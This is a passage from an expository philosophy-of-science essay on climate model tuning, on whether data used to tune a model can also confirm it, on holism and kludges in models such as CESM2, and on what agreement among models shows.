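Mauritsen and Roeckner describe in unusual detail how their team tuned a model to past warming. After their institute submitted its model to the fifth phase of CMIP, the developers found several programming errors in the atmosphere code. Some affected the conservation of energy, and others the handling of partly cloudy grid cells. The developers finished a corrected version in October 2013 and soon discovered that its climate sensitivity was about 7 K, twice the previous 3.5 K.

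The increase came from low clouds over tropical oceans. In a warmer climate, shallow convection (small rising currents of moist air) carries more moisture from the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere into the layer above. The corrected model had almost all its low cloud in that lowest kilometre. As the air there dried, the clouds disappeared and more sunlight reached the sea, which caused further warming.

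The old model had already warmed more than the real Earth during the twentieth century, and doubling its sensitivity would have made this worse. The developers decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K without restoring the errors, and at one point discussed rejecting anything above 4 K.

To do this they had to measure sensitivity often, and the usual method was too slow, taking weeks or months. It requires running the full model until the ocean settles, which takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years, then quadrupling carbon dioxide and simulating another 150 years. The team instead ran only the atmosphere, in two runs of ten simulated years each that could both finish overnight. One run used observed sea surface temperatures, and the other raised them by 4 K everywhere.

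The comparison shows how much more energy the planet loses to space for each kelvin of warming, a quantity called the feedback parameter, λ. A planet that sheds extra heat easily needs to warm less to regain its balance, so sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ. The team estimated it by comparing each new version with the old model:

sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × λ(old) / λ(new)

Suppose the old model loses an extra 6 watts per square metre with the warmer sea, or 1.5 per kelvin, and the new one loses only 3, or 0.75 per kelvin. The estimate for the new model is 3.5 × 1.5 / 0.75 = 7 K. The shortcut ignores some effects, such as melting sea ice, but it worked well enough. For one version, it gave nearly 5 K and the full method gave 4.8 K.

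The most effective change was to make the shallow convective clouds mix more with the surrounding air. Rising air then left more moisture between about one and three kilometres up, so the model formed clouds there too. In a warmer climate, increased cloud in this layer partly made up for cloud lost below. The first tests increased the mixing rate tenfold. Other changes later raised the sensitivity back to that of the 4.8 K version, and correcting this left the sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. The team found a compromise after discovering that the formula for stratocumulus, which forms low sheets of cloud, also affected the sensitivity. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 K.

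The tuned model matched the temperature record very well. The observed temperature only occasionally fell outside the range of 100 runs with slightly different weather.

RealClimate thought tuning was probably justified to avoid a sensitivity of 7 K, because plenty of other evidence rules that out, but not to reach a specific value within the plausible range. Mauritsen and Roeckner answer that they were aiming to match the temperature record, and that changing the sensitivity was only a means. This is a fair defence of the model as a tool for simulating past warming. But they also say that the figure of 3 K came from the team's collective experience, without any elaborate calculation. The resulting 2.8 K is therefore not independent evidence that the Earth's sensitivity is close to 3 K.

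### How errors in sensitivity and aerosols cancel

A model can match past warming with the wrong sensitivity if its forcing is wrong in the opposite direction. The main uncertainty in forcing comes from aerosols, small particles from sources such as burning coal. They cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter and longer-lasting, but scientists don't know exactly how much they cool it.

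Rearranging the formula that Hausfather and colleagues applied to old projections shows the problem. With the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide rounded to 4 watts per square metre, it gives:

warming = response per doubling × forcing / 4

Here, "response" means the warming while the climate is still adjusting. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far produced a forcing of 3 watts per square metre in two models, but the models differ in how strongly aerosols offset it. Later, greenhouse gases increase and the air becomes clean, so the forcing in both models is 6.

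| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response per doubling | 1.6 K | 2.5 K |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Net forcing so far | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Warming so far | 1.0 K | 1.0 K |
| Warming at a forcing of 6 | 2.4 K | 3.75 K |

The models agree on total warming so far, but their projections of future warming differ by 1.35 K. The total so far alone gives no reason to prefer one model.

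Checking that a model has a realistic present climate doesn't solve this problem either. In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) made two alternative versions of a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory by changing uncertain cloud parameters while keeping the energy balance right. The climate of 1981–2000 was almost the same in all three versions, but the cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre. Over the twentieth century, the original model warmed by 0.22 °C, one alternative by 0.57 °C, and the other hardly at all. The observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 °C.

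The version that warmed by 0.57 °C best matched the temperature record. Hourdin and colleagues point out that, to get this result, the researchers had to let cloud droplets start turning into rain at a smaller size than observations support. This made the cloud process less realistic, so the match probably depended on some other error.

The timing of past warming provides more information than the total. Aerosol cooling grew until about the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse gas forcing kept rising. Mauritsen and Roeckner set the sensitivity to 7 K in a simple two-layer model that closely imitated their full model, and it warmed about 0.5 K more than the Earth did. Increasing the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre made the total warming match, but the simulated world was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Several high-sensitivity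 models in the sixth phase of CMIP have the same fault.

This partly distinguishes between models like A and B. It is evidence against very high sensitivity combined with strong aerosol cooling, but a smaller difference in sensitivity would be harder to detect. Past warming can also be modest despite high sensitivity, even without strong aerosol cooling, if the sea surface warms in a geographical pattern that temporarily helps the planet lose heat. Mauritsen and Roeckner consider this the main remaining possibility.

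### Whether the same data can count twice

Many climate scientists conclude that data used for tuning should not also count as evidence for the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took this position in its fifth assessment report. Philosophers call using the same data for both purposes double-counting.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it is legitimate in principle. They use Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Choosing a parameter value already applies this reasoning, because the data favour some values over others. More controversially, they claim that the same data can also favour one model over a rival after scientists have tuned both.

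Suppose models A and B each have one uncertain parameter with four possible settings, all equally plausible beforehand. The table gives the probability of the observed warming under each setting:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |

After tuning, the models fit equally well, since the best setting of each gives a probability of 0.6. But before tuning, the observed warming was twice as probable under A as under B. In general:

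P(data | model) = Σ P(data | setting) × P(setting | model)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over all settings. If A and B were equally credible beforehand, the data make A twice as credible as B. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require a separate set of data or use the evidence twice in a single calculation.

The plausibility of the settings matters too. If laboratory measurements had left only a 5% chance that B's third setting was right, the probability of the data under B would drop to 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the data would favour A by ten to one. For the same reason, the GFDL version with implausible rain gains little support from matching the past.

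Steele and Werndl also find double-counting in published climate research. In 2002 Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared simple climate models that included only human influences with others that also included natural ones. They used temperature records both to narrow down the aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity and to compare the two kinds. The best-fitting versions all included natural influences. The records seem to be some evidence about natural influences, even though they also helped to set the parameters.

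The philosopher John Worrall is stricter. He argues that when scientists already accept a general theory and use data to fill in a missing number, the data support the completed theory but not the general one. That is right when the general theory could have fit any result. If modellers could adjust a model's aerosol forcing to produce any warming from 0 to 1 K, the fact that it produces 0.6 K is almost no evidence for the model. But Harvey and Kaufmann's models could not fit every possible record, so the fit was informative.

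Steele and Werndl acknowledge that Bayesian reasoning has limits. If modellers considered a model only because it seemed likely to fit the record, they must not call it plausible at the start and then count the fit as new support. Similarly, a detective who suspects a visitor because of an earring at the crime scene can't treat the earring as further evidence against her. Data that favour model A over model B also don't show that A is good, because both may leave out something important. To calculate overall confidence in A, scientists would need to know how probable the data are if some model nobody has thought of is correct. That probability may be impossible to estimate for predictions of a much warmer climate.

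### What a successful prediction adds

*A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (Frisch, 2014) defends a moderate view called weak predictivism. On this view, predicting an observation supports a model more, under certain conditions, than fitting the model to it afterwards. Frisch argues that climate modelling meets these conditions because the models are opaque. A successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that scientists would find hard to detect by inspecting it.

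Suppose two models simulate the cooling after a volcanic eruption equally well. One team published its result before the cooling happened, while the other adjusted its model's cloud parameters until the model fitted. This history is useful evidence only because nobody can examine both models completely. The first model's success cannot have come from tuning to that cooling, but the second model may fit only because its team adjusted it.

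Frisch disagrees with Steele and Werndl less than it may seem, and he even offers a Bayesian version of his view. Steele and Werndl's calculation works when scientists can list the possible settings, judge how plausible each one is, and find out how well each would have fitted. Researchers can do roughly this with a fast, simple climate model. With a full climate model they cannot run most of the settings, and developers also change formulas along the way. The average in the table is then unknown, so nobody can say how much of the fit is due to tuning. Data that played no part in development are then especially valuable.

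Statisticians can get some of this benefit from old data through cross-validation. They fit a model to all the data points except one, test it on the missing point, and repeat this for every point. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, note that this gives unused data a special role even though every point eventually serves for both fitting and testing. But the standard method assumes that the data points are independent, and successive years of global temperature are not. Redeveloping a full climate model with part of the record hidden would also be impractical, since the developers have already seen the whole record.

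For the Max Planck model, Frisch's point seems stronger. The team would probably have kept adjusting the model if it had still warmed too much, so its match with total past warming is weak evidence that the model is right. Its match with the timing of the warming is somewhat better evidence, because the team was aiming for a particular sensitivity, not trying to match each rise and fall in temperature. The old projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked passed a stronger test than either, because they were made before the warming happened.

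### Automated tuning

Manual tuning depends on a few experts who know a particular model well, and other people can't easily repeat it. Machine learning can now do much of the search for good parameter values. In *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 Climate Model with Machine-learning based Emulators*, Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) applied it to the atmosphere of ICON, a German weather and climate model, on a grid of about 80 kilometres. They ran the model with many randomly chosen combinations of parameter values and trained an emulator, a fast statistical imitation, to predict its output. The emulator could then estimate the results of many more combinations than they could run on the model itself.

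They chose among these combinations with a method based on history matching, which rules out bad settings instead of looking for the single best one. A standard measure of how bad a setting is compares its error with the uncertainties:

I = |observed − predicted| / √(σₒ² + σₑ² + σₘ²)

Here σₒ is the uncertainty of the observation, σₑ that of the emulator, and σₘ the error that modellers are willing to tolerate because the model is imperfect. They often reject a setting if I is above 3. Suppose a setting gives 248 watts per square metre where satellites measure 240, and σₒ, σₑ and σₘ are 1, 2 and 2. Then I is 8 / 3, or about 2.7, and the modellers keep the setting. If further runs reduce σₑ to 0.5 and the prediction stays the same, I rises to 3.5 and the modellers can reject it.

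Bonnet and colleagues obtained a version with an energy balance within their target of 0 to 1 watt per square metre. They also identified the parameters that mattered most, including the humidity at which clouds form in the upper troposphere and the speed at which cloud ice falls.

History matching can also fail by rejecting every setting. *Quantum Bayesian Optimization for the Automatic Tuning of Lorenz-96*, a 2025 study of a toy climate model, treats such a failure as a useful warning that the model may be unsuitable. Someone tuning by hand can more easily settle for the least bad result.

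Automation could therefore make a tuned match more informative. If researchers record which settings they tried and how many gave an acceptable match, others can better judge whether the model fitted easily or only within a small, unlikely range of settings. Researchers can also make projections with several versions that match the past equally well and see how much the projections differ. Bonnet and colleagues cite a French group that found a set of configurations as good as its manually tuned model.

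Even with an automatic tuning tool, people still have to choose the targets, the range of each parameter and the error to tolerate. If they tolerate too little error, the tool may keep only settings in which errors cancel. Hourdin and colleagues warn that trusting such a tool blindly may be riskier than tuning by hand, because experts notice unphysical behaviour they never thought to include among the targets.

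Replacing a formula with a learned component doesn't remove the need for tuning either. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a version of ICON in which machine learning replaces the formulas for how cloud droplets and ice grow and fall. Two of the usual tuning parameters disappeared because training had already fitted the new component to data. The researchers still had to retune turbulence, convection and cloud cover, as they would after any change to the model's physics.

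## Kludges, and whether errors can be traced to parts of a model

Because modellers tune the parts of a climate model to work together, it is hard to tell which parts make the model match observations and which make it fail. This is Duhem's problem again, which rests on the Duhem-Quine thesis that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because every test also relies on other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. The fault could have been in Newton's law of gravity, in the observations, or in the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers guessed that there was an unknown planet and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation when Mercury's orbit also differed from calculations, but there the fault was in Newton's law.

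Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this problem is especially stubborn in complex simulations, particularly climate models. They hold a kind of confirmational holism, the claim that we can test a model only as a whole and cannot credit or blame its parts separately.

### Why the parts might not come apart

The argument runs roughly as follows:

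1. The modules of a climate model interact throughout a run, so the model's behaviour is not the sum of what each module would do alone.
2. Modellers add kludges, pieces of code with no principled reason behind them, because they make the whole model work as it stands at the time.
3. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, so modellers cannot simply take the earlier ones out.
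4. So scientists cannot work out how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures.

Lenhard and Winsberg call the ability to trace a model's errors to its parts analytic understanding. For complex climate models, they consider it "either extremely difficult or even impossible" to achieve.

Modularity is the practice of building something complicated from parts that people can make and test separately. Herbert Simon, who studied how complex systems are organised, illustrated its value with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Tempus adds one piece at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds units of ten pieces and then joins them together, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that picturing a simulation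 as a gigantic clockwork of this kind is misleading.

Climate models have modules, but Lenhard and Winsberg describe their modularity as fuzzy. The atmosphere and ocean modules exchange heat and water throughout the run, rather than combining their results only at the end, so each keeps changing the conditions for the other. Modellers also develop each new formula inside an existing model, and may adjust it to compensate for faults in the formulas already there.

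Lenhard gives an example of a kludge from chemical engineering. Engineers simulated an absorption column, a large steel vessel, partly with commercial software whose code they could not see. It was common knowledge in their field that this code was poor, so they modified their own code until the whole simulation gave the expected results in familiar cases. Their changes had no theoretical basis and could start to cause errors if the supplier ever corrected the software.

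The philosopher William Wimsatt calls the dependence in the third step generative entrenchment. Once later parts of a system rely on an early feature, changing that feature disrupts them, even if the original choice was arbitrary. Correcting a mistake can then make the output worse, as the Max Planck developers found when their model's climate sensitivity doubled.

Lenhard argues that tuning blurs the boundaries between parts even more, because modellers judge each parameter by the output of the whole model, with every other parameter at its current value. Lenhard adds that modellers cannot judge a cloud formula until its parameters have values, so they cannot test the formula separately from the tuned values. That is true, but they can test the formula and its tuned values together outside the full model, as some groups do with a single column of air.

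Lenhard accepts that programmers could prevent kludges from piling up if they kept reorganising their code, though deadlines and borrowed software discourage this. One exception to entrenchment is the second version of the Community Earth System Model, CESM2, which the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) released in 2018. Danabasoglu, Lamarque and colleagues report in *The Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* that its developers kept the old method of solving the equations of motion but changed every atmospheric parameterisation except the one for radiation. A single new scheme replaced the separate formulas for shallow convection, condensation and the air near the ground.

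### What the early comparisons left unexplained

Lenhard and Winsberg also appeal to the history of climate modelling. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their atmosphere models with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Scientists hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to particular parts. About a decade later, the organisers reviewed the results and conceded that some errors remained unexplained. CMIP began with similar hopes, but these had almost disappeared from its plans by the third phase. Another group removed many complications by comparing simulations of an imaginary planet covered entirely in water, but still postponed explaining why the models differed.

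O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, raises three objections. One is that Lenhard and Winsberg say nobody can trace errors in these projects, yet concede that scientists have traced some. This refutes the claim that tracing errors is "impossible", but not the claim that it is "extremely difficult".

O'Loughlin also finds it unclear what would count as analytic understanding. If scientists trace an error to the cloud formulas, a holist can always ask whether the formulas cause all of it or only half. No evidence could then count against holism, and Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to cite the comparison projects in its favour.

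The remaining objection is that they argue from the complexity of a single model, but their examples all come from comparisons of many models. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to make no more than one change at a time in order to understand cause and effect. The AMIP models differed in many ways at once, and nobody knew in detail how every group had built and tuned its model. Explaining the disagreements would have been hard even if each group had understood its own model perfectly. This explanation is compatible with the one based on complexity, however, since the models differ in so many ways partly because each one is so complicated.

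AMIP also led to 26 smaller projects for diagnosing errors, and O'Loughlin shows that some of them succeeded. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance the simulated heat flows at the sea surface in 15 models. In some models, the oceans had to carry heat north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected clouds, which affect how much sunlight reaches the sea. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds with the observed one, the oceans carried heat in the right direction. This tested their suspicion, because the substitution might have made no difference. But the result pointed only to clouds in general, and didn't identify the faulty formula in any particular model.

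Expectations about which part of a model causes its errors can also be wrong. In 1997 Sengupta and Boyle compared four models descended from the same code, three of which used the same convection formula. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more than the convection formula, although it would have been natural to expect the three models that shared it to make similar errors.

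Pitari and colleagues found a more specific cause in 2014 by comparing only four models, each described in detail. The models simulated what would happen if people put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. In one model, the polar air above about 20 kilometres cooled more than in the others. The researchers attributed this to ozone chemistry, because that model left out reactions on the surfaces of the particles that form from the sulphur dioxide.

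### The NCAR diagnosis

A group working on its own model can follow Schneider's law, because it can change one thing and run the model again. While NCAR's scientists were developing CESM2, they repeatedly checked that it reproduced the climate of the past century and a half. Then they switched to new emissions data, prepared for the sixth phase of CMIP. According to Snider (2019), in *NCAR's new climate model is running hot*, the simulated twentieth century no longer warmed as much as the real one. (O'Loughlin writes that the simulated temperatures were too high, but the centre's own account is that there was too little warming.)

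The fault could have been in the model, the data or both. Mayernik (2021), in *Credibility via Coupling*, explains that the data had already been corrected several times, including for errors that NCAR's modellers had helped to find. One version of the model matched past warming with the old emissions data but not with the new. By varying the model's settings and inputs, the scientists traced the difference to the parts that produce clouds. Cloud formation depends on aerosols, so different aerosol emissions led to different clouds. CESM2 represented this link in more detail than its predecessor. Developing the model took nearly 300 runs.

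Nobody found further errors that required new data, so the team made the model less sensitive to aerosols until it matched past warming again. They then measured its climate sensitivity, which they had not deliberately adjusted, at 5.3 K, 1.3 K higher than in the previous version. Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues (2019), in *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)*, attribute part of this increase to the aerosol changes, because they also altered how the model's clouds responded to warming.

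O'Loughlin can point out that the team found the part that mattered. Lenhard and Winsberg can answer that a repair to the effect of aerosols also changed the effect of carbon dioxide, which is the kind of interaction they had in mind.

The diagnosis also left open whether the new cloud formulas were wrong. They produced clouds that looked more realistic than the old ones, and Andrew Gettelman, who led the study, worried that the high sensitivity might be correct. Replacing a part shows what difference it makes while everything else stays the same, but not whether the new part is faulty, because the old part may have been offsetting an error elsewhere. Castillo Brache (2022) therefore argues in *Fixing High-ECS Models* that replacing parts one by one goes a long way towards answering holism, but has limits.

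### How much each part contributes

*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, 2022) later tested CESM2 on the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Physical traces of past temperatures suggest the Earth was then about 5.6 °C colder than just before industrialisation, but the model made it about 9 °C colder. The researchers restored the previous model version's cloud formulas one at a time. They also tried two changes to the new formulas, removing a cap on the number of ice crystals in clouds and shortening the time step from 600 seconds to 75.

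The table shows how these changes affected climate sensitivity. With a coarser grid and a simplified ocean, the sensitivity started at 6.1 K instead of 5.3 K.

| Change to CESM2 | Climate sensitivity (K) | Difference (K) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | |
| Old formula for how ice crystals start to form | 3.8 | −2.3 |
| Old formula for how droplets and crystals develop | 4.3 | −1.8 |
| Old formulas for turbulence and shallow convection | 6.2 | +0.1 |
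| All the old cloud formulas | 3.7 | −2.4 |
| No cap on ice crystals | 5.0 | −1.1 |
| Shorter time step | 4.8 | −1.3 |
| No cap and shorter time step | 4.0 | −2.1 |

Restoring the two old formulas for ice and droplets would lower the sensitivity by 4.1 K if their effects added up. Yet restoring all the old cloud formulas lowers it by only 2.4 K. The effects probably overlap because both formulas influence how much ice the same clouds contain. There is then no single correct way to divide the extra sensitivity between them.

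The cap and the time step are easier to separate. Together they account for 2.1 K, not far from the 2.4 K sum of their separate effects. The agreement is even closer for the cloud feedback, which is the extra sunlight the Earth absorbs per degree of warming because its clouds change. Removing the cap reduces this feedback by 0.16 watts per square metre per kelvin, shortening the time step reduces it by 0.21, and doing both reduces it by 0.36. So whether two parts' effects add up can depend on which quantity scientists measure.

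These figures help address O'Loughlin's complaint that analytic understanding is unclear. If such understanding requires giving every part an exact share of the blame, it can be impossible even in a simple system. The area of a rectangle depends on its length and width, and we understand how, though nobody can say what share of the area is due to the length. Scientists can likewise understand how two cloud formulas work together without being able to divide the result between them.

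Scientists could measure every overlap by trying every combination of old and new parts, but each added part doubles the number of combinations. Three parts require 8 runs, ten require 1,024, and twenty require more than a million. Each of the ice-age runs covered 100 simulated years, so scientists can try only a few combinations and must use what they know about the physics to choose them.

Zhu and colleagues had reasons besides the improved output to blame the cap and the time step. Removing the cap made the treatment of clouds that contain both ice and liquid water more physically consistent, and a shorter time step generally reduces discretisation error. This makes their diagnosis more convincing than one based only on improved output, which could come from a new pair of offsetting errors. A version of the model with both changes has a sensitivity of about 4 K and simulates the ice age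 and twentieth-century warming well. The cap looks much like a kludge that scientists were able to find and remove.

### Strong and weak holism

Lenhard and Winsberg's phrase "extremely difficult or even impossible" covers two claims. Strong holism is the claim that nobody can attribute a complex model's successes or failures to its parts. Weak holism is the claim that scientists can identify some of the causes, but that doing so takes many runs, and what they learn about a part may stop being true once they change the parts around it.

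The work on CESM2 is good evidence against strong holism and for weak holism. The cap accounted for about 1 K of sensitivity in that version, given its other formulas. Another centre's model may have no such cap, or may contain something that makes the cap harmless. Lenhard's later remark that holism "comes in degrees" also fits weak holism better.

Under weak holism, methods can still improve. O'Loughlin suggests that modellers compile an "error repertoire", adapted from Deborah Mayo, listing past errors, their sources and how scientists detected them. Before looking at a model's output, modellers would also write down which errors they expected. They could start with three or four models whose developers take part in the comparison. Modellers would need to revise the list regularly, because the signs of an error may change when the rest of the model does.

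Comparisons of many models have also become more informative since AMIP. In a presentation on the sixth phase of CMIP, the climate scientist Mark Zelinka described how coordinated experiments and standard data formats let researchers compare dozens of models fairly quickly and find out why the new models were more sensitive than their predecessors. The main cause seems to be how clouds respond to warming. As in Gleckler's study, the comparison identifies a process, but each centre still has to find the code responsible.

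Lenhard and Winsberg also conclude from holism that climate models can be expected to go on giving different forecasts, a view they call convergence scepticism. Weak holism supports this view less firmly than strong holism would, because scientists can trace some of the disagreements and correct the faults behind them. But four years passed between the release of CESM2 and the publication of the ice-age diagnosis, and climate centres keep changing their models while such work goes on. New disagreements may appear as fast as scientists can explain the old ones.

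## What agreement among models shows

Climate models disagree about how much the world will warm, but all of them show warming when carbon dioxide rises. Agreement between models built by different people looks like a reason for trust, although models can also agree because they share a mistake. People can notice agreement without following the steps of any run. Astronomers relied on agreement when they compared several imaging methods before publishing the first picture of a black hole. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 that treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence.

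### Independent lies

The idea comes from ecology. Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the biology or from one of the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they all lead to a similar result, Levins called it a robust theorem, because it doesn't depend on any one model's simplifications.

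One of his robust theorems was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. He derived it from three models. One had only a few distinct environments, another had a continuous range, and the third added simple genetics.

He contrasted this with the claim that populations able to grow faster are smaller on average. The claim follows from a standard equation for population growth:

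dx/dt = r x (K − x) / K

Here x is the size of the population, r its maximum growth rate, and K the number the environment can support. When K drops, a population with a high r falls towards the new limit faster, which lowers its average size. But if predators also remove a share p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.2, for example, the population settles at 500 if r is 0.4 and at 800 if r is 1. Levins concluded that the result was too fragile to assert as a biological fact, since one extra term can reverse it.

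William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to anything people can detect in several ways, and supported it with a simple probability argument, which Schupbach sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If n methods are each wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong at once is pⁿ. For five methods that are each wrong a fifth of the time, that chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

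### Whether agreement is evidence at all

In 1993 Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that comparing models with each other involves no observations, so it cannot be evidence about the world. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if every model is false, or scientists don't know whether any is true, the shared result may be false. Ecologists and climate scientists know that all their models are strictly false. Orzack and Sober added that models chosen because they share an assumption are not independent.

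Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model usually has true parts and false parts. Suppose a shared core C leads to a result R when combined with any of the simplifications V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. If the simplifications cover every possibility, C alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range, scientists can still be more confident that C usually leads to R. Scientists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

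Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, makes this more precise with a model of predators and prey, in which V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b their efficiency in turning prey into offspring. Both populations cycle endlessly, averaging r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. If r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the averages are 100 predators and 500 prey. If a pesticide that kills both species then lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the average number of predators falls to 80, but the average number of prey rises to 700, because the pesticide also kills the predators.

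This result, the Volterra principle, also holds in modified versions of the model. If the environment can support at most 2,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, so they depended on the simplifying assumption that there was no such limit. The pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700 and reduces the predators from 75 to 52. The principle also holds if predators can eat only so much.

Weisberg then looks for the structure that produces the result in all the models, and links that structure to the result in a conditional statement. If the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, and nothing else interferes, a general pesticide will help the prey. Weisberg accepts that comparing models does not confirm this statement. Earlier evidence that equations of this kind can represent real populations supports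 it. To predict what will happen in a particular orchard, an ecologist must also show that the structure is present there and that nothing interferes.

This answers Orzack and Sober's objection, but it limits what agreement can show. Comparing models helps scientists find out what follows from the core the models share, while the evidence for that core comes from elsewhere. In climate models, laboratory measurements strongly support the part of the core that describes how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, but they don't settle how clouds will respond.

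### The cost of a shared flaw

Agreement among models could be stronger evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and all five answer yes. Each yes is four times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. If the errors are independent, the five answers together multiply the odds of yes by 4⁵, or 1,024. Someone who started out 50% sure should now be 99.9% sure.

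Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the models share a flaw that makes all of them give the answer yes regardless of the truth. The probability of five yeses is then:

if the true answer is yes: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.395

if the true answer is no: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.100

The odds rise only about 3.9-fold. A single model with the same chance of the flaw would raise them 0.82 / 0.28, or about 2.9-fold, so the other four models add little. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw would reduce the factor from 1,024 to about 32.

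| Number of models, all giving yes | Rise in the odds if independent | Rise in the odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 |

After three models, further agreement weakens the case. Ten independent models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would all give the right answer only about 11% of the time, so unanimity looks suspicious. The same problem arises with real climate models, although their success rates are unknown and most questions about the climate have more than two possible answers. Adding models does little good if they are likely to fail together.

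### What climate ensembles would need

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked what would have to be true for agreement among models about the future climate to matter. Agreement might mean that the models' shared prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be considerably more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure, meaning less likely to fail if one assumption proves wrong.

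To infer from agreement among models that a hypothesis is likely to be true, scientists need good reason to think that at least one model in the ensemble is right about it, even if that model is wrong in other respects. They might have such a reason if the ensemble covered enough of the plausible ways to represent the climate, or if similar ensembles had a good record on similar questions. But climate centres don't choose their models to cover the possibilities, and nobody has a long record of checked projections for the end of a century.

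Agreement among models should make scientists considerably more confident in a hypothesis only if agreement is much more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In the example with five models, the ratio of these probabilities was 1,024 with independent errors and 3.9 with a possible shared flaw. Climate models share some known limitations, such as grids too coarse to represent individual clouds, so scientists have trouble showing that the ratio is high. Shared assumptions also make the evidence less secure, because finding one of them false could undermine every model at once.

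Parker concluded that none of these arguments worked for the ensembles of the time, and called the findings "disappointing". She was assessing what agreement adds, so physics and observations could still support the projections well. Hausfather and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing record by checking old projections, but only for global temperature over a few decades.

### A shared causal core

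Lloyd thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to climate models' outputs and too little to the evidence for what goes into the models. In the kind of robustness she defends, the models share a causal core and match observations, while their other assumptions vary and have empirical support of their own. Her example is 58 simulations of the twentieth century from 14 models. All the simulations included rising greenhouse gases and showed warming late in the century. The models' causal core is the set of equations for how gases absorb and emit radiation. Lloyd argues that the evidence for the varying assumptions also supports this core indirectly, because the core keeps working when scientists combine it with different well-supported assumptions.

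This is a claim about what caused past warming. Parker was asking about future climate, so both can be right. Lloyd illustrates the difference with measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but it is a poor predictor of who will fall ill.

Tuning limits how much Lloyd's argument can support. Models can share the same core and match past warming but differ considerably in how strongly they respond to carbon dioxide, as the two models with different aerosol cooling showed. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that greenhouse gases cause warming than evidence of how much warming they cause. In the forthcoming paper *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen also argues that agreement between models cannot confirm a claim about the world without the right kind of indirect support.

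### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach rejects independence as the standard. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He wondered whether the grains' unusual shape was the cause, but other pollen moved in the same way. He also considered a life force, but mineral powders moved too. These experiments had a lot in common, so a fault in one would often have affected the others. Each was still worth doing because it ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin used many such results to argue that invisible movements within the liquid caused the jittering.

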